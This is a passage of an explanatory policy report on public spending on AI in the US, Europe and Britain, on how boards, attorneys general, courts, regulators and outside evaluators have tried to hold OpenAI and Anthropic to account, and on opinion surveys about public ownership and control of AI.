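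Friar wrote that night that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. The next day, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that other companies would replace any that failed. Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. He added that the company had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States.

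Reporters soon found a letter OpenAI had sent to the White House on October 27, nine days before Friar spoke. In it, OpenAI asked the government to extend the 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, and to offer grants, loans or loan guarantees to manufacturers of equipment the industry needs.

Altman's denial is consistent with the letter, because the guarantees requested there were for manufacturers and the tax credit was for data centers. But the credit could easily cost taxpayers more than a guarantee. On $100 billion of data centers, the credit would cost $35 billion for certain. If the government instead guaranteed $100 billion of loans, with a 10% chance of default and half the money recovered, the expected cost would be $5 billion. That average doesn't reflect the timing, since the government would probably have to pay during a crash, when tax revenue was falling too.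 And unless the government asked for shares or a fee, it would bear the losses while OpenAI's owners kept the profits.

Federal lending already helps AI indirectly. Within two weeks of Friar's remark, the Energy Department announced a $1 billion loan to Constellation Energy to restart a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the reactor's power for its data centers. Constellation has to repay the loan.

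### Contracts, research computers and the Genesis Mission

In mid-2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop military uses of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered civilian agencies a year of access for $1, presumably because staff who get used to a product are likely to want it when the price goes up. An ordinary purchase like this is the easiest kind of public spending to justify, as long as the agency needs the service and can change suppliers.

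(The Pentagon's budgets can make its support for AI look much larger. It requested $13.4 billion for "autonomy" in fiscal 2026, but most of that was for drones and other vehicles.)

University researchers get far less. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the National AI Research Resource, which gives them computing power. The program has run as a pilot since 2024, and companies have donated many of its computers and services. In 2025 the National Science Foundation offered up to $35 million for a center to operate it. In return, the public gets very limited computing access for people who might study AI's dangers or work on problems with no market.

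Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and told the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a single AI platform. The aim is to double the productivity of American research within ten years. The order provided no new money, though the department announced about $320 million for related work that December. Twenty-four organizations signed up to collaborate, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

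Taxpayers will have paid for a public good if Genesis finds a better battery material and publishes it, but they may have to pay again to use the material if a partner patents it. The order left the department to write the rules on who owns and licenses the results, so those rules matter more to taxpayers than the size of the budget.

### Public computers in Europe and Britain

The European Union spends more of its AI money on machines that public bodies run. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 "AI factories", which are supercomputing centers with staff who help companies and researchers use them. The EU and its member states expect to spend about €10 billion on these centers and their supercomputers between 2021 and 2027. Start-ups and small companies can apply for free computing time. The public therefore gets access to the machines, and public institutions decide who may use them but don't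 own what users build.

The EU would fund larger sites differently. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion plan for up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. It later proposed that the EU cover at most 17% of the capital cost and that member states contribute at least as much, with private investors paying most of the rest. In exchange, the EU would receive computing time in proportion to its contribution. That is a more explicit bargain than any American sales tax exemption, but the EU's minority share would not let it decide how the rest of the computing time is used.

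Britain's government promised up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030. Its £225 million Isambard-AI supercomputer opened in Bristol in July 2025, with about 5,400 AI chips for researchers and small companies. Buying that many chips is routine for the largest American companies.

### Public AI as another use of the money

Governments could instead spend the money on public AI, which *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) proposes as a complement to regulation. The paper suggests it could be a service that competes with private ones, a national agency like a health service, or something closer to a library, where people could use various models and get help with them.

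Their best argument is that a government that builds AI learns how to regulate it. They also say that public AI has a built-in, enforceable form of democratic input. This seems too strong, since a ministry can ignore the public just as a company can, and they concede that the form of input would depend on how each government set up its public AI. Their main worry is that few people will use public AI unless it is roughly as good as private AI.

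In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the country's national supercomputing center released Apertus, a model that anyone can download and whose code, weights and training data are open to inspection. A nonprofit service led by Joshua Tan, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, offers it online. The larger version did about as well on general knowledge tests as Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model of similar size, but was weaker at mathematics and programming. It is far behind the frontier models of 2026.

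It was also cheap to train. The larger version took about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost perhaps $12 million to $18 million at commercial rents of $2 to $3 an hour. That excludes salaries, failed experiments and a supercomputer that cost about 100 million Swiss francs. The revenue Georgia expects to forgo in fiscal 2026 would pay for the computing in well over a hundred such runs.

Several other AI projects are only partly public. Spain trained its ALIA model on a public supercomputer in Barcelona, mainly to support Spanish and the country's other languages. In the United States, the National Science Foundation is giving $75 million over five years to a group led by the Allen Institute for AI, and the chipmaker Nvidia is adding $77 million. The institute publishes its OLMo models along with the data and methods behind them, but it is a private nonprofit that no government directs.

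These public models are useful where openness or support for a neglected language matters more than ability. A hospital, for example, might prefer a model it can inspect and run on its own machines. But public models give a government little control over frontier AI, because the companies developing it don't depend on them and most customers will choose the more capable product. A public frontier model would need much larger budgets, year after year. Like any other capability spending, it would also have to give taxpayers something that investors would not have provided.

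### Two to eight cents on the dollar

Good Jobs First, as quoted in beSpacific's *Cloudy Data, Costly Deals*, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $360 billion on capital projects in a year, mostly on American data centers. Sales tax exemptions in Georgia, Virginia, Ohio and Texas come to about $7.3 billion a year, or 2% of that. The comparison is more direct in Virginia, where the same companies reported both their investment and their tax savings. In fiscal 2025 they invested $48.6 billion and saved $1.9 billion in tax, or 4% of what they invested.

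A deliberately generous count of public money gives a higher figure:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| The four states' exemptions, doubled to allow for all the others | $15 billion |
| The Intel payment, as if it were a gift made in a single year | $9 billion |
| Faster federal tax deductions for equipment | $4 billion |
| The four defense contracts, at their maximum and in one year | $0.8 billion |
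| Genesis Mission funding announced in December 2025 | $0.3 billion |

The third item lets a company deduct the full price of a computer from its taxable profits at once, instead of over six tax years as on the ordinary schedule. The government collects most of the tax later, so the benefit is mainly the interest, worth about $1.70 on each $100 of equipment. Companies in any industry can take the deduction.

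The total is about $29 billion, or 8% of the $360 billion the four companies spent. The chip-factory credit would add billions more. But the $360 billion leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and every other investor, and the four companies planned to spend around $650 billion in 2026. Many of the subsidized data centers also do work unrelated to advanced AI, such as storing photographs and running payrolls.

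Taxpayers funded much of the early research, as Mazzucato stresses, but investors are paying for nearly all of the current construction, so it is misleading to say that the public pays for AI today. This makes the existing subsidies harder to defend. When a state adds 4 cents to a dollar that a company already wanted to spend, the company will most likely build the same data center and its owner will keep the extra money.

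The ratio also limits what a government can demand in exchange for its money, since a company that disliked the conditions could give up 4% and build anyway. Governments have more influence through sites and electricity, which a data center needs before it can open. Effingham's commissioners had a vote on OpenAI's site plan, though not on its tax break.

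## How AI companies and governments have been held to account

A county that rejects a site plan can stop a data center, but it can't change who runs the AI company or what the company trains. Since 2023 several boards, officials, courts and outside experts have tried to inspect the work of the people who direct frontier AI, or to overrule, punish or remove them. Some could force a company to comply, while others needed its cooperation.

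| Who acted | What they did | Kind of body | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Dismissed the chief executive | Private | Not on paper, but its staff forced a reversal |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware, 2025 | Set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring | Elected officials | Only by giving up the restructuring or going to court |
| A federal jury and judge, 2026 | Rejected Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI | Court | The court ordered nothing |
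| The president and the defense secretary, 2026 | Cut Anthropic off from government work | One elected official, one appointed | No, but it could sue |
| Federal Trade Commission, 2026 | Demanded documents and testimony | Appointed officials | Only if a court agreed |
| National Security Agency, 2026 | Reportedly asked for a pause in research | Appointed officials | Yes |
| Outside evaluators, 2026 | Examined models and internal data | Private | Yes |
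| California, New York and Illinois, 2025–2026 | Required disclosure and, in Illinois, audits | Elected legislatures | No |

### Five days at OpenAI

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI was then a charity that controlled a profit-making company. Its directors had a duty to the charity's mission of making AI benefit humanity and did not answer to shareholders, so on paper Altman was easier to remove than most chief executives.

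Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Altman's firing had put the sale in doubt. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him left the board.

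At OpenAI, employees' threat to walk out got Altman reinstated as chief executive after the board removed him, whereas scenario writers hope that such threats will restrain chief executives. The employees may have been right, since the board never explained its decision in detail, and a law firm later reviewed it and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. But a legal power to remove someone has little effect if the staff and the main investor would rather go with that person.

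The board also knew too little about the company it controlled. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

### What two attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its charity's control of its profit-making arm. Investors wanted a restructuring, and SoftBank later said that a $40 billion funding round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete one by the end of 2025. But American states supervise charities through their attorneys general, so OpenAI needed two of them, both elected, not to object: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, its legal home, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates. After talks with them, OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring in October.

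The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation's control doesn't come from its 26%. It has a separate right to appoint and remove the company's directors, which the attorneys general made a condition of the deal. (The US government's 10% of Intel came without even one board seat.) They also obtained the following:

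- On matters of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model that it considers unsafe.
- The head of that committee can't be a director of the company.
- OpenAI has to give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The main weakness is that the two boards overlap. When the arrangement began, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, although the conditions required a second director who did not within a year. Directors who have approved a release at the company are unlikely to overrule that decision at the Foundation.

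Even so, this is the clearest case of elected officials changing how a frontier AI company is governed. They had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity and wanted something they could block. Google and Anthropic were never charities, so no attorney general could have demanded the same of them.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, went to court accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning a charity into a business behind his back. Ruwitch (2026) reports that Musk wanted both men removed from their posts and the profit-making company dismantled. OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to pay the Foundation up to $150 billion.

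On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury in Oakland took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing OpenAI. Fortune (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. The jury was only advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge accepted its verdict. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. According to DW, the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury's finding was factual and substantial evidence supported it.

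Deadlines for lawsuits sensibly protect people from very old claims. Here the deadline also meant that the court never decided whether the charity's conversion was lawful, a question in which the public arguably had more at stake than Musk did. Musk was an odd person to represent the public, because his own company competes with OpenAI. The law mostly leaves that job to attorneys general, who had already made their deal.

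### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated purpose. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), that purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This status protects directors from investors who might sue them for putting safety ahead of profit, but it does much less to make them put safety first. Delaware law lets shareholders sue if directors ignore the stated purpose, and in a publicly traded company, holding $2 million in shares is enough. People who are affected by the company's decisions but own no shares can't sue on these grounds.

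The stronger safeguard is supposed to be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. The Trust elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. The trustees pick their own successors, so the public has no part in choosing them. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the agreement governing the Trust is not public.

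In October 2026 the Trust had left one of its four board seats empty, so the board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules that loops describes, the chief executive breaks a tie, so Dario Amodei would have won if the board had split along those lines.

Anthropic's securities filing of October 26, 2026, changed who picks the other three directors. Until then, common shareholders had elected two of them and investors with preferred shares had elected the third. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock in the filing, only one of which was for sale. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, explains that the seven co-founders jointly own one share of another class, and that this share gives them 50.1% of the votes. They can therefore elect all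 three directors by themselves. If the founders can't form a majority among themselves, their votes follow those of the other shareholders.

The Trust keeps its four seats but does not fully control one of them, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing. If the Trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and let Anthropic's employees decide by a vote. The founders have three seats and the Trust fully controls its other three, so this seat can determine who has the majority, and in a serious dispute the outcome might again depend on the company's staff.

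The sale took place on November 19. The Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the base offering at 980 million shares for about $81 billion, or roughly 5% of the company. The buyers can't outvote the founders, even with the support of every other shareholder. Bostrom's scheme for open global investment would ideally spread votes widely, but the first sale on this scale left voting control with the founders.

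The case for this arrangement, as Popular AI (2026) gives it in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, is that it could protect long-term research from demands for quicker returns. That is reasonable, since shareholders aren't the public and giving them more votes might have made Anthropic less careful. But they were one of the few outside groups that might have been able to replace some of the company's directors, and now they can't.

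Some of the new shareholders have influence beyond their votes. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion. Because Anthropic can't run without this equipment, Broadcom doesn't need many votes to get the company to listen.

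The public mainly gained information from the sale, because a listed company has to publish its accounts and main risks, and regulators can punish it for misleading investors.

### Amodei on companies and governments

Amodei doesn't think his own company's safeguards are enough. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he worries that AI will soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He cites the East India Company as a business that took on some of a state's powers. He thinks AI companies need more separation of power than ordinary businesses, and he names the Trust as one structure that provides it, but asks the industry to look for others that go further.

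To restrain companies, he proposes that independent testers examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that would speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. To restrain governments, he proposes that autonomous weapons answer to courts and legislatures as well as to commanders, perhaps with judges holding an "off switch". He would also ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country, and give anyone who faces legal action by the government access to AI as capable as the government's own. (The essay covers taxes and income support too.)

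Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the essay would revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to protect its lead. The accusation has some merit, because a large company can afford mandatory testing more easily than a small one. But a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be good, and this one would let officials block Anthropic's own models.

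A bigger worry is that officials with the power to block models could use it against companies they dislike. Amodei asks for protections against political favoritism, and by June he had a personal reason to want them.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

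In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered that his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for the first, and it argued that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. On February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers who might spy on the military or sabotage its systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the same company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

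Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

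The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism of the government, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond first. The department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which made that claim hard to believe. The ruling still allows the department to buy its AI from another company.

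An appeals panel in Washington ruled two to one for the department on September 25. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is not about "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". In May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

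Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. The full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

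Both rulings stand for now. The courts had split in a similar way over temporary orders in the spring. According to MeriTalk, that split meant Anthropic could not get Defense Department contracts but could work for other agencies, and military contractors could use Claude for work that wasn't for the Pentagon.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) makes the best argument for the government in a supporting brief. AFPI argues that a supplier should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations" because decisions about war belong to officials who are accountable to the public. Under most theories of legitimacy, AFPI is right about who should decide how a country fights, because voters can't remove Amodei the way they can remove a president.

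Anthropic's limits gave it little veto power, though, because they covered only its own product. Hegseth said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. If Claude had been the only model that could do the job, the limits would have given a private company real power over military policy. That hadn't happened in February 2026, but it could easily happen with more advanced AI.

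The punishment is much harder to defend than a decision to buy from another company would have been. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not rebut the estimate. A company with that much to lose has a strong reason to keep quiet about how the government uses AI. In this case the executive branch needed a check, and only unelected judges provided one. Congress could pass a law setting out which of these uses of AI are open to the military, so that neither a chief executive nor a defense secretary would have to decide.

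### Subpoenas and a request

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand information from a company without having a contract with it. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

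The president appoints the commissioners and the Senate confirms them. A company that ignores their subpoenas can be taken to court, so it can't simply decline to be inspected. The commission has only inspected so far, though Anthropic has said that the probe could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models. The commission also subpoenaed OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the Pentagon. This suggests that the probe is not just more retaliation against Anthropic, which the same administration was fighting in court.

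In early December *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The agency apparently could not order them to do so. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in current cryptography. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), dated December 5, announced no pause. It said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping people develop new attacks.

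The two companies may be right to continue. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month against slowing such research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. But cryptography protects everyone's bank accounts and private messages, and as far as the public record shows, the two companies decided for themselves whether to pause.

### Inspectors who need permission

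METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members nearly the same access as its own employees. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Drawing on Anthropic's internal data, METR also said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Few outsiders have had enough access to a frontier AI company's internal data to contradict the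 company in this way.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible and possibly good, but readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusion, and METR depends on Anthropic for access.

Five days later, Anthropic disclosed to investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's report may have influenced the disclosure, but nothing public establishes that it did.

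Comparing METR to bank examiners leaves out the examiners' authority, which is the most important part of their job. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to stop doing something dangerous, and the bank can't choose the examiner or end the visit. METR can only publish what it finds, and it can do that only while Anthropic keeps letting it in.

OpenAI announced similar agreements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements make it much harder for a company to mislead the public about its models, but they don't let anyone overrule the company.

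### Three state laws

Elected legislatures have required AI companies to disclose some information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

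Unlike with METR, a company won't be able to cancel an audit under the Illinois law when it gets an unwelcome result. The laws also make a company's promises harder to take back. Anthropic supported all three laws, and it will have to obey them even if it changes its mind.

The penalties are small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. Such a fine matters mainly for the bad publicity. Amodei considers all three laws transparency laws, and wants something more binding now that the risks are clearer. Under these laws the public learns more about what a developer is doing, but the developer still decides whether to release a model.

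### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The statement says that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build AI that improves itself, even as it warns people about such AI. The organizers also cite the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signers. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to go faster, and the organizers had counted more than 1,000 by November 24.

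People with such different views presumably signed for different reasons, and a thousand signatures don't establish how safe a company is. The dropped commitments are the most telling point because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Anthropic. A company promised to restrain itself, and nobody could hold it to that promise when it no longer wanted to keep it.

In his June essay, Amodei described public concern about AI as "democratic accountability working as it should". Concern can lead to accountability, as it did when legislators in three states passed laws, but concern alone doesn't give people the power to inspect, overrule or remove anyone. Anthropic went ahead with its sale the day after the statement came out, and its shares rose 17%.

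## Surveys and citizens' deliberations

The thousand people who signed the statement against Anthropic volunteered their opinion, so their signatures are weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. A survey can reach people who would never sign anything. According to July 2026 news reports on the best-known survey about owning AI, 69% of Americans wanted the public to own half of the big AI companies.

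### Where the 69% comes from

*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the result of a survey that the polling company Verasight conducted and sponsored on June 18 and 19. According to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 1,690 adults took part, but only 849 answered the version of the question that produced the 69% figure. That version said that a senator had proposed a law requiring AI companies to give half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Of those 849 adults, 21% strongly supported the proposal and 48% somewhat supported it.

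The other 841 people read the same question with Bernie Sanders's name in it, and 64% supported the transfer. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported it when the question left out his name, and that Republican support was 48% when the question included it.

According to Webull, Sanders then wrote that "69% of Americans support my bill", although support was five points lower among people who knew it was his bill. With samples of this size, that gap could easily be due to chance, though the 11-point drop among Republicans is more likely to be real.

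A bigger problem is that respondents couldn't answer "don't know" to the question about the stock transfer. In the same survey, 35% said they weren't sure who should have the final say in disputes over AI safety. If the same share had been unsure about the stock transfer, and everyone else had split as before, support would have been 45%.

The question also left out costs. Stanciuc lists some common objections, such as that the transfer would violate property rights and scare off investment, but respondents didn't read them before answering. They also weren't told whether the fund could vote its shares. So the survey is decent evidence that people like the idea of sharing in AI's profits, but almost no evidence about who they think should run the companies.

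### What happens when people hear the other side

A much larger survey did include objections. CSAIP, a group that develops policies for sharing the gains from AI, worked with the pollster Blue Rose Research to survey 56,000 Americans on 79 economic policies. Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy and then had to support or oppose it. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports that 61 of the 79 policies still had more supporters than opponents. The twelve most popular led by at least 40 points, a split of 70 to 30 or better.

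Policies on jobs and training did significantly better than policies on taxes or ownership. CSAIP gives no single reason, but notes that the tax and ownership ideas are the least familiar. One sentence of opposition is a milder test than a real campaign, in which AI companies could spend heavily on advertising. CSAIP also has an interest in finding support for such policies, although it admits that some policies it considers necessary are unpopular.

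Support also looks smaller when people pick from a list. In June 2026 Verasight asked 1,000 adults which of seven ideas they would want policymakers to adopt. The most popular, a tax on AI companies and data centers to pay every American a dividend, got 39.9% (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026). Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing. People who didn't choose the dividend weren't necessarily against it, and it is a different policy from the stock transfer. But 40% is probably closer to the share of people who would actively ask for something like this.

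The wording of some survey questions strongly favors one answer. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* quotes a question that offered a choice between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and giving tech companies incentives to innovate, even if they "profit while eliminating jobs in the US". Nearly 60% chose helping the workers, and it is surprising, given that wording, that the share wasn't higher. A supporter of subsidies could get a very different result by asking about incentives to find new cancer drugs.

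### Paying for it themselves

None of these polls asks people whether they would pay a higher tax themselves, either to build advanced AI or to make it safe. The closest is a 2024 poll by Data for Progress and Accountable Tech, which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies. Fairclough reports in *A Strong Majority of Voters Believe Congress Shouldn’t Fund AI Innovation* that most voters wanted Congress to pass consumer protection laws before spending nearly $32 billion of taxpayer money on AI research and development. That comes to about $120 a year for each American adult, but the question gave only the total, and few people can work out their own share.

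Research!America's *2026 Survey Data for Advocacy* (2026) reports more favorable views of public funding. In January 2026, 68% of adults said that Congress should invest more taxpayer dollars in science and technology. Research!America lobbies for research funding, and its survey question did not mention AI or specify an amount.

People tend to like public spending more than the taxes that pay for it. Pew Research Center's *Growing share of Americans say they pay more than their fair share* (2026) reports that 60% of Americans said in January 2026 that they paid more than their fair share of tax considering what they got from the federal government, up from 51% in 2019. *Americans Want Lower Taxes, Higher Government Spending* (Draeger, 2026) finds that people want to spend more on most major programs but oppose matching tax increases unless corporations and billionaires pay them.

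People who support taking stock from AI companies do not necessarily consent to being taxed to fund AI. Someone could favor taking half of OpenAI's shares and still refuse to give OpenAI $50.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that in a poll taken on August 22, 2025, theDATE of the government's deal with Intel, 62% thought the government should have a stake in companies that are part of national security and receive taxpayer support. That agrees with Mazzucato's view that the public should share the reward when it shares the risk. But the question assumed the companies would receive taxpayer support, so someone who opposes all such subsidies could still say yes to getting something back.

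A survey that put a price in the question would give much better evidence than any of the current polls. Economists who want to know what clean water or a nature reserve is worth to people often divide a sample at random and tell each group a different cost. A pollster could ask one group about an AI safety program that would add $20 a year to their taxes, a second group about $100 and a third about $500, and see how quickly support falls. The answers would still somewhat overstate what people would pay, because no real money is involved. James Murphy and colleagues compared 28 studies in 2005 and found that people typically said they would pay about a third more than they did when the money was real.

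The polls offer some clues about which AI spending would be easiest to defend. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked people about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life over the next ten years (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Medical research was the only area where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57% to 16%. For the economy, 19% expected a positive effect and 38% a negative one. These results don't support the premise that everyone expects to gain from advanced AI, except perhaps through medical research.

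People also react strongly to costs close to home. Annenberg found that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and early summer of 2026. Over 90% of the respondents were the same people both times, so the rise wasn't just due to a different sample. *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026) reports similar results from The Economist and YouGov, with 60% against a data center in their community and 24% in favor. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found that people most favored an approach to building them that protected consumers from high costs and environmental damage. If opinion can move 12 points in four months, a county that signs a 15-year tax deal can't rely on a poll from before the signing.

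### Whom people would put in charge

Americans don't much trust either companies or the government with AI. In a survey of more than 5,000 adults that Pew published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Opinion may have since shifted against the companies. In June 2026, 52% of registered voters thought Big Tech was a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% thought the opposite, a reversal of the 2019 result (Fox News, *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 2026).

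More people favor the government than AI companies when asked who should judge AI safety. In Verasight's June survey, 49% said the government should generally have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies, and 15% said the companies should. Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answer. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 30% chose the government and 14% Anthropic, but 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. People were also suspicious of the rules AI companies propose for themselves. Only 9% thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

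A recent poll seems to contradict this. In ITIF's *2026 AI public opinion memo* (2026), 67% of respondents said that private tech companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagrees. By 53% to 29%, respondents thought AI companies should be allowed to prevent their technology from being used for purposes like domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) dates the poll to February 25, the day after Hegseth told Anthropic to drop its limits or face punishment.

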